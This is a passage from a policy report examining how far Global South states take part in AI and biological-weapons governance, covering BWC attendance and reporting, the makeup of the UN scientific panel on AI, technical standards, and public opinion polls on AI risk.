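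One meeting is a small sample, and this one was unusual. It was scheduled for three days but opened and closed on the Monday because of procedural objections from Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The chair suspended the session for 20 minutes of consultations to resolve the dispute, but they lasted 90 minutes. The members set the dates for 2026 but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Because they decide by consensus, one objector could block the 118 other delegations, and doubling African attendance would not have changed that.

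G77 states, China, or groups of these states submitted 23 of the 44 working papers on the meeting's document list. Lesotho, Namibia and The Gambia each submitted one, the African members submitted one jointly, and Uganda submitted one for the non-aligned group. These states submitted just over half of the papers but make up about two-thirds of the members. Their shortfall in attendance was slightly smaller, since they made up nearly 60% of the delegations. However, the list gives no titles, so an entry could be a detailed proposal or just a speech that the delegation had no time to deliver.

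### How many people each state sends

Hugo and Egeland found that the largest economies sent delegations more than three times the size of those from the smallest. Russia sent the most people, averaging almost 25 per meeting, followed by the United States with about 17. The more recent numbers below come from the BWC Working Group's *List of participants* (2025), for two weeks of talks in August on strengthening the treaty, and the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional list of participants* (2025), for the December meeting.

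| State | Delegates in August 2025 | Delegates in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 8 | 17 |
| France | 10 | 12 |
| China | 10 | 10 |
| Algeria | 8 | 8 |
| Germany | 7 | 3 |
| India | 5 | 3 |
| The Gambia | 4 | 4 |
| Comoros | 3 | Absent |
| Denmark | 2 | 2 |
| Estonia | 1 | 3 |
| Bahamas | 1 | 1 |
| Eswatini | 1 | Absent |

Some delegations from the Global South were larger than those from the North. Brazil had the largest of these twelve delegations in December, and Algeria sent more people than Germany to both meetings. Brazil is a special case because a Brazilian ambassador has chaired the working group since 2023. That post is also an exception to Minor's finding that lower-income states seldom hold formal roles, although Brazil is an upper-middle-income country with a large diplomatic service.

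Job titles are more informative than the totals. Algeria's eight delegates in August included officials from the defence ministry, the police and civil protection, along with scientists from a biotechnology centre and the national Pasteur Institute. Such a delegation can answer a question about laboratory inspections on the spot. Costa Rica had five people in August, but three were interns. Denmark's two were a first secretary and an intern. Eswatini sent one official from its Ministry of Natural Resources and Energy. The Bahamas relied on the same second secretary from its Geneva mission at both meetings, much like the imaginary Talora with its overstretched diplomats.

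A small delegation is probably less of a handicap for Denmark than for an isolated state. The European Union's members submitted a joint paper in December, and 25 of the 27 attended, so other European delegates can present Danish positions. The African and non-aligned groups offer their members similar support, but about half of Africa's members were absent, which left small African delegations with fewer neighbours to share the work.

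### Why so few states file reports

BWC members can also participate from their own capitals by filing yearly confidence-building reports, which cover laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and related laws. The reports are one of the few formal ways for governments to learn what others are doing. More than half of members filed for the first time in 2021. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the record is 113 reports, from about 60% of members. By 12 September 2025 the unit had received 108 reports for that year's round and expected a new record.

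*BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024), a preprint with a later peer-reviewed version, reports interviews with people who work on the convention about why the rate is so low. The researchers invited more than 160 individuals and offices in 87 countries, and held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024. Of the interviewees, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The researchers labelled each interview passage by topic, using 73 labels, and concentrated on topics that came up in at least ten interviews or that one group raised much more often than the other.

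Many answers concerned whether governments have to submit a report at all. States created the system at a review conference in 1986 as a "politically binding" measure, and the treaty text does not mention it. Some interviewees argued that a decision adopted by consensus is as much a commitment as any other, such as the decisions that set members' yearly dues. Others regarded the reports as voluntary. Delegations were themselves divided on this. A government that considers the report optional can skip it without feeling that it has broken a promise, and training will not change that.

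The other main obstacle is the work of preparing a report. An official has to find out which laboratories, ministries and companies hold relevant information, understand what the forms ask for, and persuade everyone to answer. Interviewees said the first report takes by far the most effort, because in later years the official can update the previous one. This is a practical reason to concentrate help on states that have never filed, and it suggests that some of the recent rise may last.

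Filing a report can seem not worth the effort, because often very little is done with it. Nobody under the convention has the job of summarising or analysing the reports, so each government must read the others' itself. A ministry with one officer for the whole subject is unlikely to read a hundred. Outsiders can't do this work instead, because most governments share their reports only with other members. Only 31 of the 104 reports filed in 2023 were public. The researchers describe a cycle in which low participation makes the collection less useful and governments then see less reason to contribute.

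Interviewees from low- and lower-middle-income countries stressed the value of the reports for finding partners for scientific cooperation and assistance under Article X. Delegates from various countries also said that compiling the report had shown them who was doing what in their own system and where their laws had gaps. These benefits may persuade a small state more than an appeal to international trust would.

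The interviews are better evidence of why states are reluctant than of how common reluctance is. People who agree to talk about confidence-building reports probably care about them more than the average official does. Eleven states declined to take part, and theirs are the reasons that matter most. The researchers warn against applying their counts to all members.

Poverty does not fully explain which countries in the Middle East and North Africa file reports. Of the region's 19 members, 12 had filed a report by September 2025, a slightly higher rate than the world's. Mauritania and the State of Palestine were among the 13 that report regularly, which the support unit defines as filing in at least three of the past five years, but the much richer Kuwait and Bahrain were not. Attendance and regular reporting did not lead to fuller disclosure. Of the 20 states from the region that attended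 the 2022 review conference, only Qatar and Saudi Arabia submitted reports on their compliance with the treaty.

### Empty seats and missing seats

Most governments, 118 in all, were not in the AI forums that the UN counted. Almost all governments belong to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but more than a third of its members missed the December 2025 meeting in Geneva. The two problems need different remedies, because an invitation would have been enough to bring some of the 118 to the Bletchley summit, while the 23 African members who missed the Geneva meeting were already entitled to attend.

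Attendance at BWC meetings is also the nearest thing to a forecast of attendance at AI forums open to every state. If a universal AI meeting drew the same share of states, about 120 of the UN's 193 members would register, including only around half of African and Latin American states. An AI meeting might draw a larger share, because governments see economic opportunity in AI as well as danger and because ministers like attending summits. A long technical process in Geneva would probably draw no larger a share than the BWC does. Holding meetings in New York would help the smallest states, since most of them already have diplomats there.

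## Who writes the expert reports, technical standards and research

Delegates at a meeting on AI or disease usually argue over texts that other people wrote. A diplomat who has never tested a language model relies on an expert report to learn what the model can do, and a regulator may copy a definition from a technical standard. The people who write these documents therefore influence which hazards governments discuss. Counting authors by country is harder than counting states, because one person can have a passport from one country, a degree from a second and an employer in a third.

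### How the UN chose its forty experts

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 without a vote, so no government objected strongly enough to ask for one. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for 40 members with outstanding expertise, a balance of regions and of men and women, and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

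UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call for candidates for the scientific panel on AI in October 2025, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Guterres said there were more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed them, and Guterres recommended 40 in February 2026. The United Nations reported that the General Assembly appointed the 40 eight days later by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

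The American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had picked the panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. She also said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The complaint about transparency has some merit. The selection criteria were public, but the Assembly decided on all 40 names together, so a government that disliked one choice had to accept or reject the whole list.

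Each year the panel must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, and it can add shorter briefs on single topics. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and may update the General Assembly up to twice a year, but it has no power to make rules. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so a Pakistani member does not speak for Pakistan.

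### Three ways to count the panel

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each expert's nationality and a short biography. The table sorts the 40 experts by nationality, employer and UN regional group. For nationality and employer, it counts China and Mexico in the Global South but not Türkiye. For regional group, it adds up the African, Asia-Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean groups.

| Rule | Global South | Elsewhere | Unclear |
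|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| UN regional group | 22 | 18 | 0 |
| Current employer | 7 | 27 | 6 |

By nationality, the panel is evenly split between the Global South and the rest of the world. A stricter count, based on G77 membership and excluding China, also removes Mexico and gives 17 Global South members. Counting by UN regional group gives two more than counting by nationality, because Japan and South Korea belong to the Asia-Pacific group. The Western group has about 15% of the UN's member states but 15 panel members, almost 38% of the total. Africa has 28% of the states and eight members, or 20%.

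Only seven of the 20 southern nationals clearly work for an institution in the Global South: Loreto Bravo in Chile, Teresa Ludermir in Brazil, Vukosi Marivate in South Africa, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda, Balaraman Ravindran in India, Leslie Teo in Singapore and Jian Wang in China. Another seven work for institutions in the North. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, for example, and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada.

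The remaining six don't fit either column. Maria Ressa co-founded a news site in the Philippines and is a professor at Columbia University in New York. Tuka Alhanai works in Abu Dhabi for New York University. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, runs a laboratory in Kenya for Microsoft. The UN's biographies list no employer for Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico or Haitao Song of China. They also list no location for the company that Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde heads. Counting all six as southern would bring the southern total to only 13.

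Emigration explains much of the gap between 20 and 7. The General Assembly asked for outstanding expertise and geographical balance, and appointing an African scientist at a leading American university helps with both. Of the eight Africans on the panel, only Marivate and Nakatumba Nabende clearly work for an African institution.

The cap of two members per nationality also does little to limit the presence of American institutions. Only two members are listed as American nationals, but at least 11 of the 40 work for American universities, companies, non-profits or their subsidiaries. Counting Ressa's post at Columbia and Alhanai's at New York University would raise the total to 13. Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two members, the most the rules permit, and one of the two at each university is an African national. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce have one employee each.

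### Checking the claim of two thirds

*The Illusion of Inclusion*, an article in Envoy magazine, claims that over two thirds of the panel either come from the Global North or hold a second nationality from a Global North country. It does not list names or give a method. Its author once worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where officials from poor countries held senior posts although their own countries had few nuclear scientists.

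More than two thirds of 40 means at least 27 people. By nationality, 20 members come from outside the Global South. Counting the nationals of China, Mexico, Singapore and the UAE as northern would raise this to 25, still two short. The claim could be true if at least seven of the 20 southern nationals also held northern passports, but this can't be checked from the UN's list, which gives only one nationality for each member.

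The employer count does reach 27, but reclassifying one person, the Turkish physicist Melahat Bilge Demirköz, would reduce it to 26, which is below two thirds. Envoy's separate claim that most members work for northern institutions or multinational technology companies is sound, because it would hold even if every doubtful case were reclassified. The article makes a smaller error in saying that the members come from 40 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, so the number is 37.

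The article also interprets absences from the February 2026 vote as quiet dissatisfaction. Of the UN's 193 members, 121 voted or abstained and 72 took no part. The article says that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent. Hugo and Egeland found that small states also miss many disarmament meetings, so without statements from the absent governments, protest is only one possible explanation.

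### What an employer's address leaves out

The article's more serious charge is that the panel includes people who have moved abroad but leaves out the institutions of their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé's career suggests that someone who works abroad can also be tied to an institution at home. He is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, his home country. Counting by main employer places him in the North and leaves out the centre.

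Where someone works is also a poor guide to what they know or think. Orji, who works in Canada, studies equitable and human-centred AI, while Coello Coello's research has mainly been on optimisation algorithms, which have no obvious connection to how AI harms people in Mexico. What each member has studied, and where, is a better guide to their knowledge of local hazards. Experts with southern employers are not necessarily independent either, since a state laboratory or a national technology company can put pressure on its staff just as Meta or Google can.

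The counts matter differently for the three arguments for inclusion. For fairness, even 40 southern nationals would not give any population a say, because members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments. For knowledge, the employer count has some value, since a researcher in Kampala probably hears about a new fraud in Uganda sooner than a researcher in Zürich does. For compliance, the vote to appoint the panel may matter more than who is on it. A government that voted for the panel may find it harder to dismiss the findings, though the same reasoning suggests that the United States will find it easy because it did not vote for the panel.

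### What the panel wrote in its first report

The panel had little time for its first assessment. It first met in March 2026, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July. Members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, or four to five times a week. Members with a full teaching load would have found it hard to attend every meeting. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

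The panel's money came from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic fund. The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions. Dependence on rich donors is a weakness if one of them withdraws, but it does not show that they influenced the text. The drafting staff came from the United Nations University and answered to the panel on content.

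Southern concerns are prominent in the panel's report. The panel devotes separate findings to unequal access to AI and to languages that AI systems serve badly, and gives examples from Africa, such as machine translation into Tigrinya that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". It also suggests that a scam using AI in East Africa might rely on mobile money and local languages, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not account for. If the argument from knowledge is right, southern members would be expected to raise hazards like this. But the report is weak evidence for that argument, because the scam is hypothetical, researchers had already published the translation errors, and the panel does not attribute passages to individual members.

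The panel's mandate is to summarise existing research, so a stronger test is unlikely. Nakatumba Nabende can insist on including a Ugandan study only if someone has already done one. According to the United Nations report, evidence on the effects of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and economists have mainly studied advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. To show that AI's effects on jobs can vary by country, the panel compares two rich countries, the United States and Denmark. Even a panel with balanced membership will probably produce a summary skewed towards rich countries, unless it spends much of its time pointing out gaps in the research.

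The panel also cites UNCTAD for the claim that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". This is a looser version of the UN AI Advisory Body's 2024 count, and it was out of date by the time the panel cited it.

On biosecurity, the panel writes that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but it lists misuse by non-state groups among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Its mandate excludes military uses of biology, so a government that wants to know whether AI could help another state's weapons programme needs another source. A country with no intelligence service or laboratory able to study the question has few alternatives.

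Before the UN panel's report appeared, Danish's *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (2026) set out what developing countries might want from it. Danish works at the South Centre, a policy research organisation of developing countries in Geneva. He asked the panel to estimate how much value AI companies take from southern countries' data, to study who gains and who loses as AI spreads, and to map the forums where states discuss AI and show whose priorities they reflect. The panel partly met the request for a map by listing the main forums, which it calls partial and ad hoc. On the value of data, it reports only that the AI supply chain, including data collection and labelling, needs further investigation. Three months was too short to produce such an estimate, so the 2027 report will be a fairer test of the panel's response.

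### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

A second expert assessment, the International AI Safety Report, began outside the UN. The UK government published an interim edition, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The most recent edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to the British think tank BISI's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 independent experts wrote it, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries, the EU and international organisations such as the OECD.

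The figure of 30 countries is the number of governments that nominated an adviser, and does not show where the authors live or how many of them come from the South. Advisers also have a weaker role than authors, since they comment on a text that others draft. If only slightly more than 30 governments nominated someone, roughly 160 UN members had no nominee, whereas every member had a vote on the UN's panel. However, the report's authors do not need the General Assembly's approval, so they can probably reach conclusions about frontier models without worrying about who will vote on their reappointment.

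Measuring how far the report concerns low- and middle-income countries would require sorting its references by where their data came from. The UN panel's description of the field suggests that only a small share would use data from those countries. Counting how often the report mentions them would be less useful, because a hazard such as an engineered pandemic would affect poor countries even if the chapter about it never named one.

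The two assessments are not independent. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is the first-named author of the 2026 safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa. The UN panel cites the safety report repeatedly, including for its central idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Choices made in writing the safety report can therefore reach the UN panel's readers too. Some overlap is reasonable, since repeating a review of 1,451 references would waste the panel's time. But a government with no link to the safety report cannot fully make up for that by having a national on the UN panel.

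### Who can draft a technical standard

Because technical standards can become requirements in practice, a seat on a drafting group may be more valuable than a seat at a summit. The UN panel mentions SC 42, a joint AI committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC. National standards bodies, such as the Kenya Bureau of Standards, join such committees as participating or observing members. Participating members vote on drafts and can appoint experts to the working groups that write them. Observing members receive the documents and can comment but not vote.

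A country listed as an observer may have no one taking part in the drafting, and the same can be true of a participating member. Experts usually do the work unpaid, so their employers have to give them the time, which is easier for a large technology company than for a university in Kampala. The experts also act in a personal capacity, as on the UN panel, so counting them by country only shows who appointed them. The best measure of influence would be how many of each country's comments changed a draft.

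Makers of synthetic DNA wrote some of their own rules through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol sets out how members should screen orders for dangerous sequences and check the customers placing them. In 2024 ISO's biotechnology committee published a standard for synthesised genes that also covers screening. A country without a DNA manufacturer has nobody to send to the consortium, but it can still join the ISO committee if its standards body can find a specialist whose employer will release them for the work.

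AI companies have at least as much control over how their products are tested. They design most of the methods for checking the safety of their own models, according to the United Nations panel, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. American institutions produced 59 of these models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. That last figure is slightly higher than the "fewer than ten" that Cai and Guan took from Stanford's figures. Most governments in the North are therefore also absent where companies design these tests. Britain or Germany may still be better able than Kenya to question a test because they have more specialists to examine it.

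### Poor countries as the subject of research

In health security, the study of how countries prevent and respond to outbreaks, the literature concentrates on poor countries. For *The role of health systems for health security* (2022), Brown, Bridge and colleagues worked with the WHO to review two decades of publications on how health systems relate to health security. They searched seven databases for peer-reviewed articles in English, sorted the results by relevance, and found about 200 that qualified (203 in one chart, 204 if you add up the categories in the text).

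Of these articles, 93 referred specifically to low- and middle-income countries and 35 to high-income countries. Another 29 compared countries at different income levels, and 47 had no geographical focus. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was the most studied outbreak, with 35 articles.

Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see the Global South as a source of danger to everyone else. As evidence, they note that more than half of the articles on Europe and North America dealt with pandemics, infections such as Ebola and Zika, travel medicine or international action on health security. They also found that researchers often treated security as the protection of states and their interests, and gave much less attention to the health of individuals. They suggest that this outlook left rich countries complacent before COVID-19, because many had assumed that threats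 would mostly affect the South.

The subject counts alone do not show that researchers think this way. Countries with weak hospitals and frequent outbreaks are sensible places to study how the two are related, and an author in Kampala may write about Uganda because she wants to protect Ugandans. The four researchers' reading of individual articles for the review is better evidence, although others might have grouped the same articles differently.

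The review did not count authors by country, so the number 93 shows only where the problems under study were. The reviewers gave addresses in Leeds, London, Brussels, Sydney and Geneva, all in high-income countries. They accepted articles from any country but only in English. This rule probably excluded some local work on Ebola from Guinea, one of the worst-affected countries, where the official language is French. It would also have excluded work on Zika that Brazilian researchers wrote in Portuguese.

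*Generating Evidence From Contextual Clinical Research in Low- to Middle Income Countries* (Hasan, Rasheed and colleagues, 2021) brings together several counts from the wider field of global health, which suggest what an authorship count might show. At 27 specialist journals, 68% of editors and 73% of editors-in-chief came from high-income countries. In global surgery, 51% of authors had affiliations only in high-income countries, and more than two thirds of first and last authors had at least one affiliation in a high-income country. The first author normally did most of the work, and the last author normally led it. These figures are several years old, and surgery may differ from outbreak research, which depends more on samples and staff in the affected country.

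Hasan and colleagues, who work mostly in Pakistan, India and South Africa, also report that grants for collaborations usually go to the northern partner, and that southern researchers who depend on that money hesitate to complain. These researchers can end up as "gatekeepers" who give visiting scholars access to patients and data but have little part in the planning. They may still be listed as authors on the resulting article, so the partnership would look balanced in an authorship count even though one side had chosen the research question.

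The article's example, heart disease in children, shows what science can lose in this way. More than 90% of children born with heart defects are born in low- and middle-income countries. Many reach a surgeon late, with complications that doctors in rich countries rarely see, so guidelines from rich countries can be impractical. The doctors treating them have little research on what to do instead. Foreign donors provide about 90% of research money in low- and middle-income countries, according to the article, and prefer to spend it on infectious diseases, vaccines and nutrition.

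Outbreak research benefits from that preference, so a shortage of money is probably less of a problem there than in cardiology. The bigger problem may be who chooses the research questions. A donor worried about Ebola reaching Europe will readily pay for early-warning surveillance, but may be less interested in the clinics that would treat the patients.

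## What people and governments in the Global South say about AI risk

Opinion polls, regional policy documents and the work of southern researchers only partly support the view that the Global South worries about bias and job losses while only rich countries worry about catastrophe. People who want more countries in AI governance often assume this view is correct.

### Hope and worry in richer and poorer countries

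*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a survey of 25 countries that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, conducted in the first half of 2025. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States. It interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico and three other countries, so nobody there needed a phone or an internet connection to take part. Pew described AI as technology that learns human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked people how they felt about its increased use in daily life.

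| Country | Had heard nothing about AI | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Equally both | No answer on feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 35% | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 20% | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| Kenya | 49% | 17% | 31% | 43% | 10% |
| South Africa | 34% | 18% | 30% | 42% | 10% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 14% | 32% | 49% | 5% |
| Mexico | 27% | 13% | 35% | 47% | 6% |
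| Brazil | 30% | 10% | 48% | 37% | 5% |
| Germany | 4% | 17% | 29% | 53% | 1% |
| South Korea | 21% | 22% | 16% | 61% | 1% |
| United States | 5% | 10% | 50% | 38% | 1% |

Pew surveyed nine middle-income countries and sixteen high-income ones. In the median middle-income country, 31% of adults were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 36% in the median high-income country. The median share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. Differences within each group were much larger. Brazilians were about as worried as Americans, and South Koreans were less worried than Indians.

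Income made a much bigger difference to whether people knew about AI. India and Kenya were the only countries surveyed where less than half the public had heard even a little about it. About a quarter of Indian respondents did not say how they felt about AI, and they should not be counted as either calm or hopeful.

### Why online polls find more optimism

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG studied public attitudes towards AI in 47 countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Half the people in emerging economies think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies. The "emerging" group includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which are high-income countries.

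The researchers surveyed over 48,000 people, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, but recruited them through online panels, which in poorer countries tend to reach people who live in cities and have more education. India shows how much this can matter. Gillespie and colleagues name it among the six emerging economies with the most consistent pattern of high use and trust, and they report that 80% of people in emerging economies regularly use AI on purpose. Pew interviewed Indian adults in person at about the same time, and only 46% had heard anything about AI.

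Including the people these surveys missed would probably have made the results less hopeful. In Pew's data, people with less education were generally more concerned than excited, while those online almost constantly were more likely than others to be excited. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap between rich and poor countries remained after they controlled for age and education. Those controls don't make up for the missing people, because a farmer who has never been online may differ from an internet user of the same age and education.

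Ipsos, which also relies mainly on online interviews, covered 32 countries in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). It found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's results for Latin America, where only 10% of Brazilians and 13% of Mexicans and Argentines were mainly excited. The difference may come from the samples or from the questions, since a person can believe that AI products do more good than harm and still dislike how quickly they are entering daily life.

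Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute at Stanford University, uses 2025 Ipsos data to place Southeast Asian countries among the world's most optimistic about AI. More than 80% of respondents in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. However, this expectation is not necessarily optimistic, because someone who expects to lose a job to AI could share it.

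The figures showing the most enthusiasm for AI come from the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation that surveyed 61,316 people in 32 countries in August and September 2025. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports that 92% of Nigerians and Ghanaians said AI mattered in daily life. A few months earlier, Pew had found that only 61% of Nigerians had heard of AI. That gap and Saudi Arabia's efforts to build an AI industry are both reasons to want independent confirmation of the FII Institute's results.

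The online studies still show that people can trust AI and worry about it at the same time. Gillespie and colleagues found similar concerns across countries about cybersecurity, misinformation, job loss and other harms. People in all 47 countries had more confidence in AI systems' technical ability than in their safety. The higher trust in emerging economies is therefore poor evidence that people there want fewer rules.

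### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew also asked people how much they trusted their own country, the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Indians had the most confidence in their own country, at 89%, while only 27% trusted China. More Nigerians trusted the United States (79%) and China (79%) than Nigeria (46%). Kenyans also trusted all three foreign powers slightly more than their own country. Brazilians had little confidence in any of the four, and only 36% trusted even their own country.

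The Pew answers do not fit the idea that people in the South generally regard foreign regulation of AI as an imposition. But Pew asked about effectiveness, and a Nigerian may think the US government can control AI companies without wanting it to decide what is acceptable in Nigeria. In the Melbourne study, a clear majority in every country endorsed international law and regulation of AI.

None of these polls shows how people in the South view catastrophic risk, so they give no basis for saying that Kenyans care more or less than Britons about it. Pew did not ask about it, and the harms that Gillespie and colleagues list range from loss of human contact to unequal access but do not include engineered pandemics or systems that escape human control.

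### What the regional documents cover

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed its AI strategy in Ghana in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe four groups of risk.

| Group | Risks in the African Union's strategy |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Electronic waste, carbon emissions, and data centres that threaten water supplies |
| System-level | Data protection failures, bias and discrimination |
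| Structural | Unemployment, gender inequality, intellectual property and unequal access to AI |
| African values | Misinformation, damage to human rights and democracy, and loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity |

Okolo and Raji connect the environmental risks to Africa's experience of pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, much of it caused by companies from the Global North. Frontier-safety agendas rarely include water use and electronic waste. Unemployment and the loss of indigenous knowledge also fall outside these agendas, because a model can cause both while working as its developer intended.

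The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by severity, as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk, while the African Union sorts risks mainly by what they damage. A ministry can use the African Union's list to decide what to watch, but not which danger to deal with first. The list also has no obvious place for a hazard that would damage everything at once, such as a pandemic engineered with the help of AI.

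As Okolo and Raji describe them, none of the four groups covers biological weapons or AI systems that act outside their operators' control. This omission is only weak evidence that African officials dismiss extreme dangers. At a West African workshop in April 2024, an African Union director raised the lack of rules for lethal autonomous weapons, a concern that does not appear in the AI strategy.

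Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It promotes ethical AI and builds on UNESCO's recommendation, so it shares that text's emphasis on human rights and inclusion. ASEAN followed in February 2024 with a voluntary guide for organisations that design or deploy AI. Its seven principles include security and safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. A bank in Manila could use them to review a lending tool, but they would do little to help a government decide whether a new model gives a bomb-maker too much assistance. Both texts are about ethics and are more than two years old, so they are poor evidence of what these governments think about today's frontier models.

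Governments can also put a risk in a strategy and then do very little about it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Nigeria's lower house has considered a bill that would require risk assessment, but Okolo and Raji note that it does not sort risks into levels and lacks detailed technical requirements. Many African governments have barely begun to protect people from either the everyday harms of AI or its catastrophic risks.

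Official documents may also leave out what people outside government want. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, Sequera Buzarquis gives the view of TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital-rights group. She objects that AI "safety" is usually defined too narrowly, and that governments using cost-benefit analysis can push basic rights aside. She also writes that language models work worse in Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and are virtually nonexistent for more than 400 indigenous languages in Latin America.

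Paraguay's technology ministry recommended trying "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies test new products, before the country passes specific AI rules. Sequera Buzarquis fears that companies would use them to experiment on people who have no clear protection if something fails. She also wants cross-border reporting of AI incidents and shared safety thresholds, and she criticises the lack of a binding treaty. Her government, by contrast, was one of only two that voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. A forum that heard only from Paraguay's diplomats would get a misleading picture of Paraguayan opinion.

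### Orembo's argument about African harms

Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. After the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, she argued in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) that safety work overlooks the South. She separates "model risks" from "deployment risks". Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses the system on a particular population.

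She gives the examples of credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers from loans and an automated welfare system that offers no way to appeal. In both cases, the model could pass every frontier safety test and still do serious harm, because the danger depends on the lender or welfare office as well as the software.

Orembo next argues that a developer's transparency report can protect people where journalists read it, a regulator investigates and a court can order compensation, but may change nothing in a country where those institutions are weak. She concludes that safety rules written for countries with strong institutions can fail elsewhere even if companies follow them exactly.

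Delegates in Geneva made related complaints. According to Orembo, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards, and a South African asked for frameworks that fit developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that when a few places hold most of the AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about AI's risks. In these remarks, none of them denied that frontier models are dangerous, and Orembo calls the concerns about those models "legitimate".

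The case for a narrower agenda is that testing laboratories have limited expertise. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they have no special knowledge of welfare offices in Malawi. Data protection authorities and financial regulators seem better placed to handle unfair lending. Orembo's point about weak institutions is a good answer, since a regulator that exists in law but does not function cannot take over the work. But it may be a better reason to build that regulator than to change what the British institute tests.

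Orembo's distinction is also not sharp, because the damage from a model's capabilities depends on local conditions too. Segun and colleagues warn that AI programming tools can find weaknesses in government websites whose security is already poor. The ability to find such flaws is a model risk in her terms, but the harm is greater where defences are weaker. An AI-assisted outbreak would likewise do more harm in a country with few laboratories. Her argument that risk depends on the surroundings therefore also gives African governments a reason to take frontier risks seriously.

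The title's claim that the global agenda "cannot see" African harms is too strong. The UN panel's report covered the mistranslation of medical terms into Tigrinya, and Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. Her narrower claim, that testers seldom study how models behave in African languages and institutions, is easier to defend.

### Southern researchers who want catastrophic risk on the agenda

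Segun and colleagues are 25 researchers, most of them at African institutions. They include Adan, who argued for inviting southern countries to Bletchley, Bissyandé of the UN panel, and one of Orembo's colleagues at Research ICT Africa. Their definition of AI safety covers "existential" risks from frontier models as well as ethical, economic and environmental ones. They also adopt the International AI Safety Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole, and add African cases to this northern list.

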